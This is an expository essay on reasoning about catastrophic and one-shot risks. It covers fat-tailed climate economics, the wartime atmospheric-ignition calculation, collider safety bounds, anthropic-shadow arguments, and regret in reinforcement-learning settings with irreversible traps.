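Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not include any policy. Millner analysed the simplest one, giving up some consumption now for a certain return later, and found that the best amount to save is finite even when the first unit saved has infinite value. He did not think this solved the problem for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The return on spending to cut emissions is uncertain, and if some of the catastrophic tail remains however much is spent, the expected loss can be infinite under every policy.

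In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman conceded that societies do not pay infinite sums to avoid catastrophes and that anyone can remove the infinity by thinning or cutting off the tail of the probability distribution. He objected that the result then depends on how they do it. He also doubted that people could wait and correct course later, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after a century and about 20% after a thousand years. He compared a reader who finds both sides equally credible to a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about the need for fire insurance, and said the homeowner should not decide by tossing a coin.

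The theorem survives only in a conditional form. When the evidence is thin compared with the worst loss people are willing to consider, the answer depends on the limit they place on that loss, and the evidence does not supply that limit. With ten observations and a spread of 0.1, any floor on consumption above a hundred-millionth of today's level gives the same answer, 1.03, so the infinite expected loss has no practical importance. With a spread of 1, lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% raises the answer from about 22 to about 70. The claim that an infinite expected loss is itself a reason to act does not survive, because the infinity comes from outcomes that no society could distinguish from extinction.

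### How much has anyone learned about climate sensitivity?

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, was Weitzman's main example of a quantity whose extreme values are hard to rule out with evidence. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put climate sensitivity at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values.

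*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls as a power law, to climate sensitivity. Both give exactly a 50% chance that sensitivity exceeds 3 °C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C. The chance that it exceeds 10 °C is 1.4% under the Pareto distribution and about 7 in 10 million under the normal, a ratio of about 20,000.

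Nordhaus thought that physical evidence could bound the sensitivity. Antarctic ice shows temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Part of that relationship exists because warming releases carbon dioxide, so attributing all of it to the greenhouse effect must overstate the sensitivity. After adjusting for the stronger warming near the poles, he got an upper limit of roughly 11 or 12 °C. Weitzman argued that no such limit caps the loss, because nobody knows what 10 °C of warming would do. The damage formula in Nordhaus's model, which he had meant only for small temperature changes, gives a loss of 19% of output at 10 °C. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, a 10 °C rise would, by that formula, leave it 44 times its present size instead of 55.

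Yearly temperatures are a slow way to learn the climate sensitivity. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad estimated in 1999 that a planner updating on them would need more than 90 years, and that cutting emissions would slow the learning by weakening the signal. Andrew Leach showed in 2007 that it could take far longer if a second feature of the climate was also uncertain. Kelly and Zhuo Tan reached a more hopeful result in 2015. In their model, learning the exact value was slow, but the probability of extreme values shrank quickly because years with ordinary temperatures are evidence against them.

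A simple formula that Millner used shows why both results are plausible. If carbon dioxide suddenly doubled, the warming after t years would be

T(t) = S × [1 − e^(−K√t/S)]

where S is the sensitivity and K is a constant. Setting K at 0.4, for illustration, gives 1.8 °C of warming after 50 years if S is 3 °C, 2.3 °C if S is 6 °C, and 2.5 °C if S is 10 °C. The gap between an ordinary sensitivity and an extreme one is large enough to notice, but the gap between two extreme ones is small, and uncertainty about other influences on temperature can easily hide it. The same formula has a reassuring side. A very high sensitivity takes centuries to show its full effect, and warming by any given date has a ceiling of K√t.

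Most of the progress on climate sensitivity since 2007 has come from combining kinds of evidence. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) drew on the physics of feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Its best estimate was 3 °C. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, from 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the previous report, and gave 2 to 5 °C as very likely. If three lines of evidence each favour 3 °C over 6 °C by a factor of five, together they favour it by a factor of 125 if they are independent, and by less if they share an error.

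The prior still had some influence. Steven Sherwood and colleagues, whose 2020 assessment informed the IPCC's, put the 95th percentile for climate sensitivity at 4.7 °C. Their robustness checks, which included a different prior, raised it to as much as 5.7 °C.

The same method makes extreme values much less probable without changing the form of the tail. In a model that Millner took from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, S = 1.2/(1 − f), where f is the total feedback strength and 1.2 °C is the warming without feedbacks. If f follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6, which corresponds to 3 °C, and a standard deviation of 0.13, the chance that S exceeds 10 °C or that warming never settles is about 1.6%. Halving the standard deviation reduces that chance to about 1 in 120,000. The probability density in the tail still falls only as 1/S², but the tail now contains so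 little probability that its shape matters only if the loss is enormous.

New evidence has since made the lower end of the range less plausible. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the trend that satellites have measured in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it emits. James Hansen and colleagues argued in the same year for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, above the IPCC's likely range. The IPCC has not yet revised its estimate. People have therefore learned a good deal about climate sensitivity without waiting for the catastrophe. Weitzman's argument also depends on how much damage high temperatures would do, for which there is no comparable set of independent sources of evidence.

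### Estimating the shape of the tail

The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue instead that when tails are fat, so that a few huge events dominate the total, the average of past losses is a poor guide to future losses, but the shape of the tail can still be estimated. In a Pareto tail, the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α, so the exponent α determines how much rarer larger disasters are. Disasters at least ten times as large are a tenth as common if α is 1 and a thousandth as common if α is 3.

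For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α of 1.1, reducing the typical error of the sample average tenfold takes about 100 billion times as many observations, while reducing the error in α tenfold takes only 100 times as many. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and found a tail so fat that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. They concluded that the record supports strong precaution even though it is not enough to estimate the average reliably. About 70 events are enough to distinguish an exponent near 1 from one near 3, which makes this an exception to Weitzman's pessimism.

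Nordhaus had used the same approach to argue that Weitzman's tails are fatter than history supports. He collected ten-year changes in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and fitted a Pareto tail to the collapses. For falls of more than about 15%, the exponent was 4.2. For falls of more than about 70%, it was 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Each tenfold reduction in the output left after a collapse makes the collapse about 16,000 times rarer with the first exponent and about 230 times rarer with the second.

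Nordhaus concluded that an infinite expected value would require a risk aversion of about 4, higher than economists normally observe. That figure treats the exponent as describing the density of outcomes, but his graph fits it to their cumulative probability. The required risk aversion then equals the exponent, which is about 2.4 for the worst collapses. Weitzman's value of 2 is within one standard error of that. The record makes an infinite expected value look unlikely for national economies but does not rule it out.

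Using an exponent fitted to past disasters to predict future ones also assumes that the same process produces both. A country in collapse can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but a collapse of the whole world economy would remove both. Data from seventy-two epidemics are much weaker evidence about an engineered disease than about natural ones.

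## What can be learned about a disaster that can happen only once?

Epidemics and economic collapses recur, so smaller ones provide some information about larger ones. There is no such series of earlier events for the first explosion of a new kind of bomb, or for the first run of a machine at energies no machine has reached. These are one-shot choices, because if the disaster follows, nobody will face a choice of that kind again, and if it doesn't, the risk has already been taken.

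### Evidence that comes too late

Suppose a laboratory is considering an experiment that has a value of 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it sets off a disaster. The laws of physics already determine which will happen, but nobody yet knows the answer. The experiment's expected value is positive if the probability of disaster is below 1 in 1,001. A director whose prior probability of disaster is 1 in 500 should refuse, and one whose prior is 1 in 2,000 should go ahead.

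A reliable test beforehand would help both directors. The cautious director would see a 99.8% chance that the test shows the experiment is safe, which raises the expected value from 0 to 0.998. The bolder director would gain about 0.5 in expected value by avoiding the small chance of a large loss. If the only test is the experiment itself, the result is just as conclusive, but it comes too late to correct the prior on which the decision to run the experiment depends.

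Each Space Shuttle flight had its own chance of failure, so one success was little evidence that the next flight would be safe. Here, by contrast, a single safe run would show that every later run of the same kind is safe. But a director can get that evidence only by going ahead with the first run, which is too late to help decide whether to take the risk.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle called a decision "crucial" if the people making it cannot rule out that it will permanently destroy the circumstances in which they made it. He gave the example of Napoleon at Waterloo, who could not fight the battle a hundred times and count how often the Prussians arrived too late. His defeat ruled out another attempt, which a win would have made unnecessary.

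Crucial decisions need not be catastrophic. A company that builds an enormous factory changes its own market and can't go back to find out what would have happened had it waited. The economist Paul Davidson later argued that an economy in which people make crucial decisions is non-ergodic, meaning that the frequencies of past events do not predict those of future events.

### Does a unique event have a probability?

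Shackle did not think probability was much use for such decisions, because an average over many trials does not help someone who gets only one. He proposed instead to measure how surprised a person would be by each outcome. Others have gone further and denied that a unique event has a probability.

In 1928 the mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency that a long series of similar cases settles towards. An insurer can speak of the probability that a forty-year-old man dies within a year, because there are many such men and a known share of them die. Von Mises held that this probability had no meaning for one particular man. A man belongs to many groups at once, such as teachers, smokers and residents of his city, and each has a different death rate.

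The American economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for cases that people can group with similar ones to measure how often each outcome occurs, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group. Knight thought that people still form estimates under uncertainty, that business consists largely of acting on them, and that people weigh their confidence in an estimate as well as the estimate itself.

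The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti took the opposite view from von Mises and defined a probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the price they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. The event need not be repeatable, but the person's prices must be consistent. Someone who would pay 30 cents for a ticket on an event and 80 cents for a ticket against it would spend $1.10 and be certain to get back only $1.

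De Finetti's ticket can't measure the probability of a disaster that kills everybody. Nobody would be left to collect on it, so a sensible buyer would pay nothing however likely the disaster was. Comparing dangers instead of prizes repairs the definition. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one of them black, and drawing the black ball has the same result as the disaster. A person who would rather run the experiment that might cause the disaster than draw from the urn gives the disaster a probability below one in a million.

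The repaired definition gives a unique disaster a probability, but does little to determine which one. One physicist can say 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion, and each can have a consistent set of betting prices. So von Mises and de Finetti would agree about how much evidence there is, but disagree about whether to call the physicists' numbers probabilities.

The disagreement has some practical importance, because a person who refuses to state a probability must still choose. Someone who goes ahead with the experiment above acts as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 1,001. One can decide without probabilities, for example by always avoiding the worst conceivable outcome, but that rule would forbid any experiment for which somebody can imagine a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing the Challenger launch with the development of AI, argues that when doing nothing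 is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, during the planning of the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists had no smaller disasters of this kind from which to estimate a frequency, so they had to calculate whether this could happen.

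Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to believe, and still found that the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could reach such temperatures. Even then, another process, which transfers energy from electrons to light, would stop the reaction.

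The report gave no probability of disaster, but one came from Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traced it to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had resolved to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time of the tests, a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

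Kent could not see how any calculation had produced that figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible process could bring about the conditions for ignition. He thought Compton had made up the number and that it was "far, far too large". Just after the war, Time had reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", a slightly weaker claim than the one he made in 2000.

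Bethe was surely right that the calculation supports no figure like three in a million. If the calculation is correct, the chance is zero or very close to it. Any larger figure has to come from the chance that the calculation is wrong, which the report did not treat as negligible. It noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than assumed, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

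The same laboratory later made an error of the kind they had in mind. On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, recounts that about 60% of the bomb's lithium was lithium-7, and that the designers had left its reactions out of their model. The designers understood nuclear physics as well as anyone alive and knew that lives depended on the answer.

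### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle accelerators raised similar fears half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008. Critics worried that a collision might produce a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. They also worried that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a lower energy state and a bubble of the new state spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

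Physicists assessing colliders had one advantage over the bomb's designers, because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many of them at higher energies than any collider can reach, and the Moon is still there. If N natural collisions of the relevant kind have done no harm, the reasoning behind the rule of three implies that the chance of disaster per collision is probably below about 3/N. The risk from a collider that produces n collisions is then probably below about 3n/N.

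How many of those trials count depends on how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. A strangelet that a cosmic ray knocks out of the Moon's surface would be moving fast and might pass straight through. Two beams that collide head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, with time to start converting its surroundings. To allow for this, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make those stars explode. From the observed rate of supernovae, they concluded that the risk from running RHIC for ten years was below 2 in 100 million. A group led by Wit Busza, which wrote Brookhaven's safety review, used the Moon's survival to bound the risk over the same ten years. Its bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion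 to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions about how strangelets form.

Kent objected to how both groups interpreted these numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But over that time, a bound of 2 in a billion per year allows for an expected one destruction of the Earth. Busza's group had first published a bound of 1 in 10,000 under one set of assumptions and called it a comfortable margin of error. With six billion people alive, that bound allows for an expected 600,000 deaths. After Kent's criticism, the group removed its reassurances and said it would not judge what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the original version. He calculated that the risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 per year to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety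 rules, even if future generations were given no weight.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be far smaller, or zero. Busza's group also thought that the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets were sufficient without the cosmic-ray evidence. That may well be right, but the conclusion would then depend on a judgement about how reliable those arguments are rather than on a count of collisions.

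### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave this judgement a formal place. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that a decision needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

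Suppose a safety report gives one in a billion, the chance that its argument contains a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it does is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

or about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. About 99% of the total comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion instead, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million.

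The table keeps the first two numbers fixed and changes the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total probability | Share that comes from a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

The disaster has never happened, but people have checked many scientific arguments, and how often they find errors gives some guide to the chance that an argument about the disaster is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British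 Medical Journal*, mostly in rounding and transcription. Physicists may be more careful, but their arguments can be long. Dar's argument has about thirty steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.

A flaw can be in the calculations, the model or the background theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory that more careful arithmetic would not have fixed, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

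No such record exists for P(X|not A). Finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the experiment is dangerous, and most flawed arguments probably have true conclusions. People who learn of a flaw mostly return to the opinion they held before they heard the argument. If that opinion was a probability p, the formula implies that P(X) is at least p × P(not A). A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore lower the probability of disaster by a factor of a thousand at most, whatever number appears in its conclusion. Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the LHC's safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) compares this with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the assessment is wrong, so the 10^−40 has no practical effect on the answer.

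Breaking the disaster into steps can make the prior easier to think about. According to Kent, a strangelet disaster requires stable strange matter, a stable negatively charged form of it, and collisions that can produce that form. If all three held, the remaining steps would be plausible. Someone who gives each of the three a 1 in 100 chance, given the ones before, arrives at one in a million for all three, while someone who gives each 1 in 10 arrives at 1 in 1,000. Both might describe strangelets as unlikely, but their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

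Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, the chance of a serious flaw in its safety report multiplied by the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, which is unusually low, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument, and concluded that the report should not be the final word.

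Nearly any doubt about the report raises its risk estimate, because there is almost no room below one in a billion. The objection that doubt could as easily lower the risk would be fair if the estimate were 30%. A more serious objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This doesn't settle how much of a mechanism somebody must describe before the risks stop cancelling, and physicists who think strangelets are barely more credible than deadly pencils will not accept a figure near 0.15%. The dispute about the LHC was largely about this prior, meaning how probable such a disaster was to begin with.

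They also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the correction had raised a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Weighting the two estimates by 90% and 10% gives about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

The best way to reduce the second term is to add arguments that fail for different reasons. Steven Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes in 2008. They argued that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate almost at once, and that one that did not would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left such black holes trapped inside dense bodies. As a fallback, they showed that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs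 and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each fail 1 time in 1,000, both fail 1 time in a million. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, both fail about 1 time in 10,000. Independence is as hard to establish here as it was for separately written versions of a program.

CERN went ahead, and the LHC has now run for well over a decade. Nobody could have used that record in 2008, but it does seem to be evidence that further runs are safe. Some philosophers and scientists have doubted even this, because if the disaster had happened, nobody would be here to observe it.

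### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped out their ancestors, because observers can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist. The paper calls the part of history that this hides the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, within a given period. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption occurred, given that people are around to ask, is

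PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that people survive one is Q = 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 keep their inhabitants. So 550 planets still have people, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. People who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. With Q = 0.01 the factor is about 50, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

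The idea had already affected the collider debate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival seems not to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a region every 10,000 years, because all observers in such a universe would live in regions that happened to survive and would see a long, quiet past.

They looked for evidence that does not depend on the observer's own survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people would probably be here to notice if one had. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because its bubble travels at the speed of light and no one could see it before it arrived, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If regions of space are sterilised at random with an average wait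 of τ years, a region lasts for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% of planets with observers would form that late, so they took 1.1 billion years as the lower limit on τ at 99.9% confidence. Brookhaven's review had estimated that the natural rate of such events was at least 1,000 times the rate from accelerators. Combined with the limit on τ, this put the annual risk from accelerators below 1 in 10^12.

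Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that a planet's formation date carries no information about most disasters. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, so a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. The objection has less force against vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming. Kent also objected that under Brookhaven's most cautious assumptions the natural rate was only ten times the artificial one, and that a risk of 1 in 10^12 is not obviously small when the loss is everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later.

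Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated limits on the risk of natural extinction from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction has been constant, the species had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and a one-in-ten chance at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000. They therefore treated 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

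Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked how far selection could distort these limits. Suppose early humans became able to study their own past through a single lucky step, which might come at any time. If extinction were frequent, the few lineages that reached the step before dying out would have reached it quickly. With a typical survival time of 1,000 years, for example, a typical observer would look back on about 1,000 years of history, however improbable the step. A 200,000-year record is therefore still strong evidence against a high extinction rate, and in this model the limits move by less than a factor of two. They move much further only if becoming an observer takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years. Every observer would then have such a record whatever the rate, so the record would be no evidence about it. The researchers thought a fixed schedule implausible because biological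 and cultural change involves so much chance.

### Is the shadow an illusion?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that none of these corrections is needed. In his view, the 5.5 in the simplest model is calculated correctly but applies to a different problem. Someone who already knew that eruptions have a probability of 1 in 2, and that none had been fatal, should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period in 11. But people who study the past know the frequency and want to estimate the probability.

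A longer record shows why the two questions differ. Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. Each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. The two hypotheses to compare are that the probability of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period and that it is 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
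|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 for 1 in 11 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 for 1 in 2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 for 1 in 11 |

Ćirković and colleagues were right that, among survivors, a single eruption is evidence for the higher chance, but survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower one. Together they favour 1 in 11 by a factor of 72, the same factor as one head in 11 coin tosses would give.

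The cancellation is general. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k eruptions among n periods. Q appears only in the last factor, which is the same for every value of P, so it drops out when comparing one value of P with another. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues themselves give for a series of disasters has this form. If every eruption is fatal and none has occurred, the expression reduces to (1 − P)^n, the same as for any other clean record. People can therefore learn as much from not having been wiped out as from not having seen a disaster that they would have survived. They also learn as little about probabilities well below 1/n.

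Thomas uses a thought experiment to argue that survival can count as evidence, even though survivors could not have observed anything else. Jill lives on Mars, safe from eruptions on Earth, and studies the Earth's geological record. She could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so everyone should agree that its survival is evidence for her. Jack lives on Earth and has the same facts about its history and the same knowledge of how eruptions work. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

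The opposite intuition comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in it learns little about small fish, because the size of the holes doesn't depend on what is in the pond. But if the net's maker had designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks the existence of late observers is like the second net, because such observers are far more likely to exist on a planet with few disasters.

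He applies the same reasoning to the earlier estimates. In the model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the time humans needed to become observers cancels out as Q does, so their uncorrected limits hold even on the fixed schedule. For vacuum decay, arguing directly from nearly 14 billion years without it gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom, who treated survival as uninformative, got a limit of 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

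Thomas's argument depends on a disputed step. A fatal eruption changes how many people will ever live, and some philosophers hold that this should affect how people reason about their own place in history. For someone who doesn't yet know who they are, being one particular person is ten times as probable in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100, so learning that they are that person is evidence for the smaller world. A person can match their beliefs to the known chances before learning who they are or afterwards, but in general not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, arguing that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a coin toss will eventually bring into existence. Matching beliefs to the chances beforehand could give a different estimate, but Jill's would change along with Jack's, so the change would not come from Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

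Defenders of the shadow can reply that in a large enough universe some planets survive even if eruptions are frequent, and that their inhabitants would see a record just like ours. This reply works if people should reason as though they were picked at random from observers who have reached the same stage of history. The first row of the table then disappears, and the record favours the higher chance by 3.9. But it is hard to see why the comparison should leave out observers at earlier stages. If it includes them, a high rate of disaster means that most observers live early in their planet's history, so living late is again evidence of a low rate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay that also defends the simple estimate, concedes that it has probably missed something, given how many capable people accept the shadow. The case against the shadow now looks stronger, but it depends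 on how to treat self-locating evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

The dispute also bears on the flawed-argument formula. Ord and colleagues used the observation-selection problem in RHIC's safety case as their example of a serious flaw that experts had missed for five years. If Thomas is right, the original cosmic-ray argument had no such flaw, and the correction was mistaken. Kent's examples of misread bounds are unaffected. A reader of the safety literature in 2006 could hardly have known which of the two arguments to trust, and P(not A) is meant to measure this kind of doubt.

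Even after correcting for the fact that we could only observe a past we survived, a long record of survival is evidence only about dangers that were present during it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore excluded nuclear and biological weapons from their limits on extinction risk. Tegmark and Bostrom could apply their own limit on catastrophic risk to particle colliders only because cosmic rays had long been producing similar collisions.

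## What if one wrong action ends the learning?

Physicists could learn from cosmic rays hitting the Moon without putting anything at risk. Usually, though, an agent learns what an action does by taking it, so its own choices determine which evidence it sees. This causes little trouble if the agent can undo a bad action. If it can't, it has to either leave a possibility untested or risk everything on one test.

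### States, actions and regret

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting, usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The current state and action alone determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent often doesn't know these rewards and probabilities and has to learn them as it goes.

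Regret measures how much reward the agent loses through that ignorance. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for the process minus the agent's expected total reward. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls and another pays $1 on 50%. If an agent always plays the worse machine, its regret is $100 after 1,000 pulls and $1,000 after 10,000. If it samples both and gradually settles on the better one, its regret grows much more slowly than the number of pulls, so its average regret per pull shrinks towards zero. Researchers usually count that as having learned the environment, whereas an agent whose regret keeps growing in proportion to time has not learned it.

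A Markov decision process is ergodic if, from any state, a suitable policy can take the agent to any other state with probability 1, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A trap is a state that the agent can enter but never leave and that rules out good outcomes, so a process that contains a trap is not ergodic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of the field considers only ergodic processes and so excludes real danger by assumption.

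### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong without that assumption. An agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that gives 0 at every step forever. The agent has no way to tell the buttons apart and no earlier experience of them.

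There are two possible worlds. In world L the left button leads to Heaven, and in world R the right one does. Say the agent's policy presses the left button with probability q. Over the next T steps its expected regret is

(1 − q)T in world L, and qT in world R

The two regrets always add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the regret is T/2 or more. An agent that is certain to press left has no regret in world L and a regret of T in world R. Tossing a coin gives T/2 in both. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the agent gets evidence about which world it is in only after it presses, so any policy must use the same q in both.

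Only the prior can guide the choice. If the agent gives probability p to world L, the left button is worth pT and the right one (1 − p)T, so moving p from 49% to 51% switches its choice from right to left. An updating agent and a committed agent with the same prior would press the same button, since neither has observed anything yet.

The agent might also be able to refuse to press a button. If staying put gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, pressing is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure which button leads to Heaven. Staying lowers the expected regret of an agent that doesn't know which button to press, but it still leaves a regret of 0.1T in both worlds, which also grows in proportion to time.

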